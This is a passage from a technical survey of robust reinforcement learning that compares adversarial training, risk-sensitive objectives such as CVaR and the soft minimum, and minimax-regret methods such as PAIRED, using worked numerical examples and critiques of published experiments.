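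Tanabe and colleagues also compared M2TD3 with domain randomisation on 19 tasks. Domain randomisation had the better average on 13 tasks. M2TD3 had the better worst case on 13, but domain randomisation had the better worst case on the other six, even though it trains for the average. In one HalfCheetah task, for example, domain randomisation scored 6,760 in the worst case and M2TD3 scored 5,270. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimising a worst case is less stable than optimising an average, and in those six tasks the instability evidently outweighed the benefit of searching for the worst case.

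Tanabe and colleagues' method had a better worst case than RARL on all 19 tasks when both used the same underlying learning algorithm. They attribute this to the way RARL alternates between the two sides. For example, if the return is φ² − θ² + 4θφ, the agent's best reply to φ is θ = 2φ, and the adversary's best reply to θ is φ = −2θ. Starting from φ = 1, the agent moves to 2, the adversary to −4 and the agent to −8, so each side's value quadruples in size every round. Small simultaneous gradient steps would spiral into the solution at zero. RARL takes a limited number of steps on each side, which reduces the problem. The two methods differed in both the number of candidates and the update rule, so the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered.

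### Adding noise to the search

Instead of starting many searches, one can shake a single search out of the wrong valley. Langevin dynamics, a method from statistical physics, adds random noise to every gradient step:

φ ← φ − η × slope + √(2η) × ε × ξ

Here η is the step size, ξ is a fresh draw from a standard normal distribution, and ε now sets the strength of the noise. With small steps and enough time, the search visits each φ with a frequency proportional to exp(−R(φ)/ε²). If the noise is weak, it therefore spends most of its time near the global minimum of R.

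Escaping the wrong valley can take a very long time. In the walker example, the ridge rises 0.55 above the bottom of that valley. Kramers' formula, a standard approximation for the escape time, gives an average of about 56,000 steps for η = 0.01 and ε = 0.3, and about 110 million steps if ε is 0.2. Four random restarts would find the right valley with more than 95% probability.

Stronger noise gets the adversary over the ridge sooner but keeps it from settling at the bottom of the valley. In a bowl-shaped valley, the noise raises the average return by ε²/2 per adversary weight. With ε = 0.3, the increase is 0.045 for one weight and about 64 for the small network of 1,412 weights, far more than the difference of 1 between the walker's two valleys. A large network therefore needs much weaker noise, and the adversary then takes far longer to cross a ridge of the same height.

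Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, added such noise to the updates of both the agent and the adversary. They aimed to sample from a mixed equilibrium, in which each side has a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. In each round, each side takes several noisy steps against the other's current weights, then moves towards a running average of the weights it passed through.

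Kamalaruban and colleagues' theory concerns two toy problems, with returns θ²φ² − θφ and θφ − θ²φ². In both, the equilibrium is at θ = φ = 0, but the gradients with respect to θ and φ are also zero wherever θφ = ½. Gradient training that starts with θφ above ½ ends at one of these false solutions. They prove that two noisy steps from such a point reduce the expected value of θφ, and they interpret this as progress towards the equilibrium.

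The result offers little help with search error, because neither example has an adversary stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. In the first problem, an adversary at θφ = ½ has already found its minimum, −¼, and only the agent is stuck. In the second, the adversary is on top of a ridge, where a slight push in either direction will move it. The product θφ is also an odd measure of progress, because the noise raises the expected value of θ² + φ², the squared distance from the equilibrium, by at least 8η over the same two steps.

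Kamalaruban and colleagues tested their noisy method on eight simulated robots, with five training runs each. It generally kept higher returns than ordinary gradient methods when they changed the robots' mass or friction. It also worked on the inverted pendulum, where the earlier method of Tessler and colleagues had failed. However, for each robot they chose the best of 24 noise settings for their method and the best of only six for the alternatives. If the settings made no difference and the scores varied only by chance, the best of 24 would beat the best of six by about 0.7 standard deviations on average.

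The gains may have another explanation. When Kamalaruban and colleagues removed the adversary and added the noise to ordinary training, the resulting policies were about as robust as those from adversarial training without noise, or more so. A better search for the worst case can't explain their robustness, because there was no adversary to do the searching. The noise may lead the agent to policies that still work when their weights change slightly, and such policies may also tolerate changes in mass or friction. Tanabe and colleagues report that the worst-case results of this method were sometimes below those of ordinary, non-robust training.

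*Robust Exploration with Adversary via Langevin Monte Carlo* (Hsu and Pajic, 2024) extends the idea to problems with a few discrete actions. It adds the noise to the networks that estimate the value of each action, for both the agent and the adversary. In one test, the agent starts near the left end of a chain of 25 to 75 states. The reward per step is 0.001 at the left end and 1 at the right end, so an agent that explores too little settles for the small reward. An adversary controls 1% of the agent's actions and tends to move it left. Agents trained with the noise generally collected more reward than those trained with other exploration methods. But the test used the same adversary as the training, so it could not reveal an attack which that adversary had missed.

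### Later results

In their slides, Hsu and Pajic present ROSE, a later version of ROLAH, with results on five simulated robots. ROSE scored higher than M2TD3 in most tests with disturbances, even though M2TD3 had the advantage of being given the range of physical parameters. Hsu and Pajic also report that using a group of adversaries has no obvious benefit when the agent chooses among discrete actions. In 2025, Dong and colleagues replaced the worst-k average with a distribution over adversaries.

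*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Adversary* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) finds that existing methods for teams of agents often overfit to the disturbances used in training, so it proposes making the adversary random. Kim and Sreenath (2026) still describe approximate adversaries as leaving blind spots, which they link to unstable training and excessive caution.

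## How can an objective give less weight to unlikely disturbances?

The worst-k average limits the influence of a single implausible adversary, but the weight it gives a disturbance depends on how many adversaries have found it, and an unlikely disturbance can be easy to find. A designer with even a rough estimate of the probabilities can include them directly in the objective. Several standard objectives do this, but they differ greatly in how much weight they give rare disasters.

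### One policy under five objectives

Suppose a policy earns a return of 100 in calm air, which has probability 0.90, 60 in gusty air (0.09) and 0 in violent air (0.01). The mean weights each return by its probability. The 5% quantile is the smallest return v for which the chance of getting v or less is at least 5%. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst cases, here the worst 10%, which consist of nine parts gusty air and one part violent air. The soft minimum is

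−(1/η) log E[ exp(−ηV) ]

where V is the return and η is a positive number that the designer chooses. It is close to the mean when η is small and close to the minimum when η is large.

Each of the last three columns of the table shows how much the objective rises, for each point of return, when the return in one kind of air improves slightly. This is the weight that kind of air gets in the agent's gradient.

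| Objective | Value | Calm | Gusty | Violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 95.4 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 5% quantile | 60 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 54 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| Soft minimum, η = 0.05 | 77.7 | 29.5% | 21.8% | 48.7% |
| Soft minimum, η = 0.5 | 9.2 | about 0 | about 0 | about 100% |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The mean doesn't reflect spread, so it gives this policy the same score as one that always earns 95.4. The quantile doesn't reflect how bad the worst cases are. If the return in violent air were −1,000 instead of 0, the 5% quantile would still be 60, while CVaR would drop to −46. CVaR doesn't reflect differences outside its tail, so the return in calm air could fall from 100 to 61 without changing it. The minimum doesn't take probability into account. The soft minimum depends on all the returns and their probabilities, but its value can be a misleading guide to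 how cautious it is. With η = 0.05 it is higher than CVaR, yet it gives violent air almost five times as much weight.

These differences change which speed the agent chooses. In the earlier example, the vehicle receives a reward equal to its speed unless a gust tips it over. Suppose gusts above 4 have a probability of 1% and always tip the vehicle over at speed 8 but never at speed 3. The minimum favours 3. The mean, 5% quantile and 10% CVaR favour 8, where their values are 7.9, 8 and 7.2, and so does the soft minimum if η is below about 1.5. If tipping over also destroys equipment worth 1,000, as in the earlier variant, the mean, CVaR and soft minimum switch to 3. The 5% quantile still favours 8, so an agent trained on it would destroy the equipment on 1% of trips.

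### From a single disturbance to a distribution

An obvious way to soften the adversary is to let it choose a probability distribution q over disturbances instead of a single disturbance. By itself this changes nothing. The agent's expected return is then

Σ q(φ) R(θ, φ)

which is linear in q. Moving probability from a milder disturbance to a more harmful one always lowers it, so the adversary puts all the probability on the worst disturbance and the result is m(θ) again. In the example, an adversary that can choose any probabilities makes violent air certain.

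To prevent this, the designer supplies a reference distribution p and penalises the adversary for departing from it. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log[ q(x)/p(x) ]

which is zero when q equals p and grows as q concentrates on outcomes that are rare under p. The adversary then minimises

E_q[V] + (1/η) KL(q‖p)

The soft minimum follows in a few lines. Let Z = E_p[exp(−ηV)], and define the distribution

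q\*(x) = p(x) exp(−ηV(x)) / Z

Taking logarithms and solving for V gives V(x) = (1/η)[log p(x) − log q\*(x) − log Z]. Substituting this into the adversary's objective makes log p cancel, which leaves

(1/η) KL(q‖q\*) − (1/η) log Z

Only the first term depends on q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the adversary's best choice is q\*, and the minimum is −(1/η) log E_p[exp(−ηV)].

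With η = 0.05, q\* raises the probability of violent air from 1% to 48.7%. The expected return under q\* is 42.6 and the penalty is 35.1, for a total of 77.7. The agent's gradient is the average gradient under q\*, so the agent trains as if it met violent air on almost half of its trips.

How much does rarity reduce the weight of a disturbance? For an outcome with return v and reference probability p, the soft minimum can be at most

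v + (1/η) log(1/p)

Making an outcome a hundred times rarer therefore raises this ceiling by only 4.6/η. If violent air had a probability of 1 in 10,000, with calm air making up the difference, its weight at η = 0.05 would fall from 48.7% to about 1%. But if the policy also lost 1,000 points in violent air, that weight would be close to 100% again and the soft minimum would be about −816. The soft minimum discounts unlikely disturbances only if the damage they do is moderate compared with 1/η. This limits it as a remedy for over-pessimism, because the implausible disturbances that distort max-min training are typically extreme.

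The right η also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect on behaviour as multiplying η by ten. The two soft-minimum rows in the table differ only in this scaling.

The reference distribution can also describe sensor noise. *Robust off-policy Reinforcement Learning via Soft Constrained Adversary* (2024) points out that the usual limit on false readings, a fixed maximum distance from the true state, fits badly with the Gaussian noise commonly assumed in engineering. It instead limits how far the adversary's error distribution can diverge from a prior, as measured by an f-divergence, a family that includes KL. In a simple case with a KL penalty, a sensor's errors are normal with standard deviation σ and the return falls by g for each unit of error. The adversary then shifts the mean error by ηgσ² and leaves the spread unchanged. Halving σ cuts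 the shift to a quarter, so a more accurate sensor faces a weaker attack.

### CVaR as an adversary with a budget

CVaR is also a minimum over distributions. It is the lowest expected return an adversary can cause if it can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, where α is the share of cases in the tail. With α = 0.1, the adversary raises the probability of violent air from 1% to 10% and that of gusty air from 9% to 90%. This leaves no probability for calm air, and the expected return is 54.

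This cap limits the weight of a rare outcome, no matter how harmful it is. If violent air has a reference probability of 1 in 10,000, the 10% CVaR gives it at most 0.1% of the weight, whereas the soft minimum can give it nearly all the weight.

When a task has many steps, the cap applies to whole sequences. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the factors by which the adversary raises them multiply too, and their product may not exceed 1/α. Suppose a robot falls only after three gusts in a row, each with a 1% chance. An adversary that can make every gust five times as likely raises the probability of a fall from 1 in a million to 125 in a million, whereas one with a budget of 5 for the whole sequence can raise it only to 5 in a million. The shared budget rules out many of the implausible combinations that a rectangular set allows. It also makes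 the calculation harder, because a dynamic program has to track the unused budget along with the state, much as Mannor and colleagues' method counts the adversary's remaining departures.

*EPOpt* (2016) trains a policy on a CVaR-style objective without a learned adversary. It draws simulators with different physical parameters from a source distribution, runs the policy in them, and updates it on the worst fraction ε of the runs. One experiment with HalfCheetah used 200 training iterations of 240 runs each. It trained the policy on all the runs in the first 100 iterations and on only the worst fraction in the last 100. The table gives the returns over a grid of physical parameters.

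| Fraction used | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3,121 | 1,461 | 1,635 | 3,395 |
| 20% | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| 10% | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| 5% | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Going from 30% to 10% seems worthwhile, since the 10th percentile rises by 1,213 points and the mean falls by only 58. Going from 10% to 5% raises the 5th percentile by 44 points, but the 10th percentile, the mean and the median all fall, the median by 347. This looks like over-pessimism, though noise may have contributed, since each update at 5% used only 12 runs instead of 24. The percentiles also weight every grid point equally, so they don't measure the tail of the source distribution that the policy trained on.

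Sampling can also miss harmful disturbances, much as search error does. A disturbance with a probability of 0.1% appears in only about one in five batches of 240 runs. The other batches provide no information about it for training the policy, however much damage it would do.

### RAPO: a limit on divergence

Kim and Sreenath replace the penalty with a limit in their method, Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization (RAPO). The adversary may choose any distribution q whose KL divergence from the reference is at most ε. For any such q and any η, the expected return E_q[V] is at least the soft minimum minus ε/η, because the penalty (1/η)KL(q‖p) is at most ε/η. Every η therefore gives a lower bound, and the highest of these bounds is exact:

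min over q with KL(q‖p) ≤ ε of E_q[V] = max over η > 0 of { −(1/η) log E_p[exp(−ηV)] − ε/η }

The right-hand side is the *dual form*, which replaces a search over all permitted distributions with a search over one number. In the example with three kinds of air, a budget of ε = 0.1 gives η ≈ 0.020. The probability of violent air rises from 1% to 6.2%, and the lowest expected return is 87.0.

The dual form covers every distribution within the budget at once. Kim and Sreenath argue that this avoids a problem with methods such as RARL, which in practice test a finite set of candidate disturbances and can miss a worst distribution that lies between them.

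RAPO works as follows.

1. For a state and action, sample m next states from a weighted mixture of K simulators with different physical parameters, and let a critic estimate the value of each.
2. Let a network called AdvNet predict η for this state and action, then adjust η by bisection so that it fits the budget ε.
3. Put the sampled values and η into the dual form, add the immediate reward, and use the result as the critic's training target. Update the agent with PPO.
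4. Score each simulator by the average value h of the next states it produces, and set its weight in proportion to its prior weight times exp(−βh). Choose β so that the weights diverge from the prior by a second budget, κ.

Step 4 applies the soft minimum's reweighting to simulators. If three simulators start with equal weights and have scores of 90, 80 and 50, then β = 0.02 gives them weights of 22.5%, 27.5% and 50%. The agent trains most in the simulator where it scores lowest, but it still trains in the other two.

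AdvNet predicts a separate η for each state and action because the effect of a given budget depends on both. Kim and Sreenath give the example of a pendulum of uncertain mass. If the policy applies a large torque, the heavier versions are more likely to fail, and AdvNet can learn to put more weight on them in that case. Its predictions need not be precise, because the dual form is flat near its maximum. In the example above, an η of 0.025, about a quarter too high, lowers the result only from 87.0 to 86.6.

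It is less clear how much AdvNet contributes. Kim and Sreenath introduce it because solving for η at every step would take too much computation, but their algorithm still corrects the network's output by bisection. The dual form requires the η that maximizes the robust value, yet AdvNet's training loss pushes that value down, with a penalty for exceeding the budget. When Kim and Sreenath removed AdvNet and computed η directly, the policies became less robust. AdvNet is meant to approximate the directly computed η, so in principle it should have no advantage. Kim and Sreenath attribute the difference to stopping the direct calculation after a limited number of iterations.

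RAPO does not eliminate blind spots either. The dual form covers every reweighting of the reference, but here the reference is only a handful of samples. With m = 16 samples, a next state with a probability of 1% is missing 85% of the time, and no reweighting can add it. Kim and Sreenath acknowledge that the soft minimum computed from samples is too high on average, and therefore optimistic. They prove that the error from using finitely many simulators shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, but this helps only with disturbances that the family of simulators can produce.

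The budget ε can also cause over-pessimism, because the adversary gets the full budget again at every step. In the earlier ten-step walk, with a 1% chance of falling at each step, the robot has a 90% chance of staying upright under the reference. A budget of 0.1 per step lets the adversary raise the chance of falling to about 8% at every step, which reduces the robot's chance of staying upright to 43%. With a single budget of 0.1 for the whole walk, that chance would be 75%.

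### RAPO's experiments

Kim and Sreenath scaled Walker2D's mass, inertia, friction and motor torque one at a time, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the standard value. The training range was 0.8 to 1.2 times. Within that range, RAPO did about as well as ordinary PPO. Outside it, PPO's return collapsed, domain randomisation delayed the decline, RARL was unstable and EPOpt was conservative, while RAPO lost comparatively little. Increasing the number of simulators from four to 16 raised the normalised return from 0.65 to 0.73 on Walker2D and from 0.50 to 0.62 on Ant. Increasing it to 32 changed little, with returns of 0.75 and 0.61.

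In a harder task, a simulated quadrotor has to move a load on a flexible cable along a set path. Training used loads of up to 0.25 kg and cables of up to 0.5 m. The harder test used a 0.5 kg load, a 1 m cable and random forces with twice the range. The table gives the average tracking error in centimetres, only for flights that did not crash.

| Method | Crashes, harder test | Error, harder test | Error, training range |
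|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| *EPOpt* | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

In the training range, RAPO performed almost as well as PPO, while EPOpt and RARL were visibly worse. This is good evidence that RAPO was not overly cautious on this task. The results of the harder test may understate its lead, because leaving out crashed flights removes the other methods' worst results.

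The crash rates are weaker evidence. Kim and Sreenath state that the rates come from 20 flights, but 12% and 16% of 20 are not whole numbers, so the true sample size is uncertain. If it was 20, a policy with no crashes could still have a true crash rate of up to about 14%. RAPO also used more computation per update than PPO. The tests used parameter sweeps and random forces rather than a newly trained adversary that searches for the policy's weakest point, so they don't measure RAPO's search error.

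### The variational method

Dong and colleagues found that over-pessimism and over-optimism do not balance out, and their 2025 method addresses each separately. To counter over-pessimism, they replace the single worst adversary with a worst-case distribution of adversaries, found by variational optimisation, which searches over distributions instead of single points. To counter over-optimism, they train the agent to maximise a lower quantile of its cumulative reward under that distribution.

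The walker with two footfalls shows how these two parts could work together. Its return is (φ² − 1)² + 0.5φ, where φ is the timing of the push, and an adversary that follows the gradient from φ = 0.5 ends in the wrong valley. Suppose the adversary instead draws φ from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.45, adjusts only the mean, and ignores the limits on φ. Averaging smooths out the ridge between the valleys, leaving a single valley as the mean varies, so gradient descent reaches a mean of about −0.75 from any starting point.

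Against the spread-out adversary, the average return is 0.22, far above the true minimum of −0.515, because many of the sampled disturbances miss the vulnerable moment. An agent trained on this average would be over-optimistic. The 10% quantile of the return is about −0.49, close to the true minimum. A lower quantile can therefore estimate the worst-case return when a spread-out adversary finds the dangerous region.

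The example works only because the spread is fixed at a suitable width. If the standard deviation is below about 0.42, the second valley reappears. If the adversary can choose any distribution, both parts of the method reduce to the worst case. The mean does so because it is linear. The quantile does so because mixing adversaries cannot push it below the quantile of the most harmful single adversary. If a return v is below the 5% quantile for every single adversary, then each of them produces v or less with a probability below 5%, and so does any mixture of them. How much the method reduces over-pessimism therefore depends on what keeps the distribution spread out, such as a restricted family or a divergence penalty.

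Dong and colleagues report that their method significantly improved on existing robust methods in extensive experiments. Because the full method takes a lot of computation, they also offer a simplified version, which they found only minimally worse. Using a quantile carries a risk in safety-critical tasks. If 1% of runs destroy the robot, a 5% quantile doesn't reflect the loss, so training doesn't teach the agent to prevent it.

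### Errors in the reference distribution

All these objectives except the minimum need a reference distribution, so errors in that distribution affect them. If the true probability of violent air were 12%, the 5% quantile and the 10% CVaR would both be 0, but a designer who believed it was 1% would calculate 60 and 54. A budget gives limited protection against such errors. The CVaR of 54 remains a valid lower bound on the expected return as long as no kind of air is more than ten times as likely as the reference assumes, so the bound is guaranteed if the true probability of violent air is 10%, but not if it is 12%.

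Budgets give no protection against an event to which the reference assigns zero probability. A limit of ten times the reference probability is still zero, and any distribution that gives the event positive probability has infinite KL divergence from the reference, which exceeds any finite budget. Leaving a storm out of the reference therefore has the same effect as leaving it out of Φ.

Designers often have no data on how likely each condition is, so they spread the probability evenly over a range, but they still have to choose a scale. Suppose friction lies between 0.1 and 1 and low friction is the most dangerous. If the designer spreads probability evenly over friction, the worst 10% of cases have friction below 0.19. Spreading it evenly over the logarithm of friction lowers that cutoff to about 0.126. The same CVaR objective therefore trains the agent on noticeably more slippery floors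 in the second case, although both reference distributions express ignorance about the same range.

A designer who doesn't trust the reference can check how much it would have to change before the preferred policy changed. In the vehicle example without the equipment loss, a speed of 8 has a better 10% CVaR than a speed of 3 as long as the probability of strong gusts is below 6.25%. The designer then only needs to know that the probability is below this threshold, which about 50 independent trips without a strong gust would establish with 95% confidence.

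## Does training on regret prevent excessive caution?

Unlike the probability-weighted objectives, minimax regret needs no reference distribution. It compares a policy's return with the best return that any policy could get under the same disturbance:

Regret(θ, φ) = [ max over θ′ of R(θ′, φ) ] − R(θ, φ)

The agent then minimises its maximum regret over the adversary set Φ, and the adversary looks for the disturbance under which the policy falls furthest short of the best achievable performance. If every policy does equally badly under a disturbance, regret is zero and the adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

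The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, brought it to adversarial reinforcement learning and gave this example:

| | Disturbance 1 | Disturbance 2 | Lowest return | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Policy B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

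Max-min training picks A because its lowest return is one point higher. Minimax regret picks B, which returns one point less than A under disturbance 2 but 100 more under disturbance 1.

Dennis and colleagues also prove a guarantee for tasks whose outcomes divide clearly into success and failure. Suppose the gap in return between the worst success and the best failure is larger than the spread of returns within either class, and that some policy succeeds under every disturbance where success is possible. Then a minimax-regret policy also succeeds under all of those disturbances.

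Regret also repairs the earlier example of the outdoor walking robot, where an impossible gust in Φ led exact max-min training to choose Crouched. If these four policies are the only ones available, their regrets are:

| Policy | No disturbance | Gust | Hard-to-find gust | Impossible gust | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0 | 0 | 50 | 35 | 50 |
| Balanced | 15 | 5 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Crouched | 60 | 32 | 24 | 5 | 60 |
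| Braced | 55 | 26 | 48 | 0 | 55 |

Training now picks Balanced, the best policy for the site.

### Implausible disturbances that a policy can survive

Training on regret picks Balanced because no policy does well in the impossible gust, where even Braced earns only 35. If Braced earned 75 there, Balanced's highest regret would rise to 70 and training would pick Braced, even though each policy would earn the same as before in any weather the site can have.

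Training on regret can still leave a policy too cautious, as in the example of the vehicle that tips over when its speed plus the gust exceeds 12. Real gusts reach at most 4, so the vehicle's best speed is 8.

| Strongest gust in Φ | Max-min speed | Minimax-regret speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 | Any | 5 |

At a speed of 5, the vehicle's regret is 5 on a calm day, when it could have driven at 10. Its regret is almost 5 in a gust just above 7, which tips it over although a slightly slower vehicle would have stayed upright. Every other speed has a higher maximum regret. Training on regret therefore limits the damage from a badly oversized Φ, but the vehicle still loses three-eighths of its earnings by guarding against gusts that never occur. With a limit of 6, training on regret doesn't help. The guarantee for success and failure doesn't apply here, because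 earnings rise smoothly with speed.

### PAIRED

To compute regret, the adversary needs the best achievable return under each disturbance, which is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues estimate it with a second agent, called the antagonist, in a method named Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED). The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to make robust. One round of training has four steps:

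1. The adversary builds an environment, for example by placing the walls, the goal and the starting point of a maze.
2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist update their policies to raise this number, and the protagonist updates its policy to lower it.

An unsolvable maze gives both agents the same return, so the adversary gets no reward for it. If faster solutions bring higher returns, the adversary's reward is highest for the easiest maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. The mazes therefore get harder as the protagonist improves.

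Dennis and colleagues tested the trained agents on hand-designed mazes, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. PAIRED agents solved a labyrinth in 40% of attempts and a harder maze in 18%. Max-min agents solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random mazes solved neither.

In a second experiment, the adversary applied torques to Hopper's joints, and its maximum strength rose from 10% to 100% of the agent's over 300 iterations. At full strength, the max-min adversary made the task impossible and kept the agent's reward at zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible, and its agent coped better with changes in mass and friction. This is good evidence that training on regret protects against an oversized Φ, but it doesn't show that training on regret is better than max-min training with a well-chosen limit on force, because the max-min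 adversary had no such limit.

### The second agent brings back search error

The antagonist's return is only a lower bound on the best achievable return. Suppose that under some disturbance the protagonist gets a return of 30, the antagonist gets 35, and the best possible policy would get 90. The true regret is 60, but PAIRED estimates it as 5, so the adversary switches to a disturbance with higher estimated regret, and the protagonist never learns to handle the first one. PAIRED has to find both a harmful disturbance and a good policy under that disturbance, and failing at either makes the protagonist look safer than it is.

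Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist minimises its highest regret if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist *jointly* choose their best response to it. If they respond separately, the guarantee can fail. For example, suppose the protagonist and antagonist always stand still and the adversary always builds unsolvable mazes. Neither agent can gain by moving, and the adversary can't gain by building a solvable maze, since both agents would still fail. This is an equilibrium, yet the protagonist has the highest possible regret on every solvable maze.

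An antagonist stuck in a local optimum could hold back the adversary. One attempted fix was to replace it with the best member of a population, but the resulting agents did worse than those trained with a single antagonist, perhaps because a changing antagonist cannot coordinate with the adversary.

The estimate can also be too high, because it compares the antagonist's best attempt with the protagonist's average. If success is a coin flip that no policy can influence, an antagonist with four attempts succeeds at least once 94% of the time. The estimated regret is then about 0.44 on average, although the true regret is zero.

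Training the antagonist longer under each disturbance would give a better estimate of regret. However, *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* points out that with a fixed amount of computation, a better estimate means evaluating fewer disturbances.

### Cheaper estimates of regret

Later methods drop the antagonist and estimate regret from the agent's own results. Many use Prioritised Level Replay, which generates random environments, called levels, and keeps those with the highest scores for training. One common score, Maximum Monte Carlo, is the highest return the agent has achieved on a level minus the return it now predicts. Another, positive value loss, measures how far the agent's results exceed what it predicted.

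*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman et al., 2024) tested both scores on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot-navigation task. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with how much the agent could still learn from a level, and correlated slightly with the agent's success rate. Positive value loss did a little better, but was so noisy that it was often high for levels the agent had already mastered.

They also tried a score of 1 − p, where p is the agent's success rate, which is close to the true regret on a solvable level. This score produced some of the most robust agents in the study when they restricted training to solvable levels, but it performed poorly without the restriction because it favoured unsolvable levels. The unrestricted score is the max-min objective for a task with only success and failure, so the comparison isolates the effect of knowing which levels can be solved, which is what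 regret adds.

That knowledge is rarely available, so Rutherford and colleagues instead train on levels with high *learnability*, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Learnability peaks at a success rate of 50% and is zero for levels that the agent always or never solves. On their four test domains, this method generally produced more robust agents than the regret estimates did. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) notes that learnability equals the variance of the return when the return is 0 or 1. However, learnability gives no weight to a level that the current agent always fails but a better agent could solve, as *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems* objects, and such a level may be the policy's worst weakness.

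*TRACED* (2025) adds next-state prediction error to positive value loss. It proves that the upper bound on the estimation error is smaller if the added term has the right weight, though a smaller bound doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) estimates regret from the agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent expects a return of 0.3 at the start, reaches a position from which it expects 0.8, and then makes a mistake. A better policy could have reached the same position and gone on to earn at least 0.8, so the regret at the start is at least 0.5. This holds if the environment is deterministic and the expected returns are correct. In practice a neural network estimates these returns, and if it overestimates them, an unsolvable level can get a high score. Mead and colleagues therefore set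 the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, which again discards levels that are solvable but still too hard.

Their estimate improved existing methods on mazes, including ones where the agent must fetch a key to open a door. They also trained a generator that builds the maze as the agent explores it. This generator did much better than replay on larger mazes with keys, but training took about four times as long.

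### When regret cannot fall any further

Perfect regret estimates would not remove all excessive caution. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward et al., 2024) describes an agent that may face ordinary mazes or one of two T-shaped mazes. The T-shaped mazes look identical but require opposite turns, and the reward is 1 for a right turn and -1 for a wrong one. The agent can only guess, so its average return is 0 and its regret is 1. In the ordinary mazes, regret is at most 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing T-shaped mazes, from which the agent has nothing more to learn, and neglects the ordinary ones.

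Beukman and colleagues' remedy works in rounds. Once the agent has minimised its highest regret, the algorithm freezes its behaviour in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary chose. It then removes those levels and minimises the highest regret on the rest, without changing the frozen behaviour. They prove that, if each round reaches equilibrium, worst-case regret across all levels stays as low as possible, while worst-case regret on the remaining levels never rises and may fall.

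Beukman and colleagues tested this on simulated robots that had either to walk or to guess an unobservable action for a large reward or penalty. With their method, the two-legged walker scored 344 without disturbance, compared with 126 for ordinary regret training and 148 for max-min training. They designed these tasks to have regret that no policy can remove, and they acknowledge that the problem had not been serious in most earlier benchmarks.

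The method needs levels that the agent can tell apart. The vehicle has to choose its speed before it knows the gust, so it can't tell the gusts apart when it chooses. The first round fixes its speed at 5, and later rounds can't change it.

### Regret against false observations

In *Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues (2024) define regret differently, as a policy's return without attack minus the *same policy's* return under attack. A robot that earns 4,000 normally and 3,700 under attack has a regret of 300, while one that never moves and always earns 0 has a regret of 0. Minimising this regret alone can therefore produce extreme caution. Belaire and colleagues acknowledge that the value-based version of their method can reduce the return without attack, and they suggest a heuristic that weighs regret against expected return.

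Computing even this regret exactly would require a search over adversaries, so the method replaces it with a sum over time steps. At each step, it takes the reward the action would earn if the observation were true and subtracts the lowest reward the same action could earn in any nearby state. Standard learning algorithms can minimise this sum without training an adversary. But the sum covers only immediate rewards and assumes that the agent moves to its next state as if its observations had been true, so it can miss an attack that gradually leads the agent into a trap.

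In a highway-driving test, all the methods scored about 22 without attack. Under attack, an agent trained with an earlier defence kept its chosen action 95% of the time, but its score fell to about 4. Attacks changed one regret-based agent's action 60% of the time, but it still scored 20, evidently because it had learned to drive where a wrong action did little harm.

The results on simulated robots are less clear. On HalfCheetah, the regret-based policy scored 4,426 without disturbance, about 30% less than a policy trained against a learned adversary. Under random observation errors, Belaire and colleagues report 4,387 for their policy and 3,414 for the adversary-trained one. But *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports 6,215 for the same adversary-trained method under random errors with the same limit. The two studies may have drawn their errors differently,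 and the case for the regret-based policy on this robot depends on which figure is right.

*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) replaces the worst nearby state with a belief, which assigns a probability to each state that could have produced the observation. Suppose an action earns 10 if the observation is true and 0 in one nearby state. The earlier method counts a loss of 10. If the belief gives the nearby state a probability of 10%, the new method counts a loss of 1. A weight λ sets how much these losses count relative to the agent's ordinary return.

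They report better results than earlier defences on robots, Atari games and highway driving, but their theorem gives little assurance. It bounds the difference between the sum the agent minimises and the true loss by γKΞ/(1 − γ), where K is the highest value of any state and Ξ limits how far attacks change the probabilities of the next observation. With γ = 0.99, K = 100 and Ξ = 0.01, the bound is 99, almost as large as the highest possible return.

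### Choosing among several policies during use

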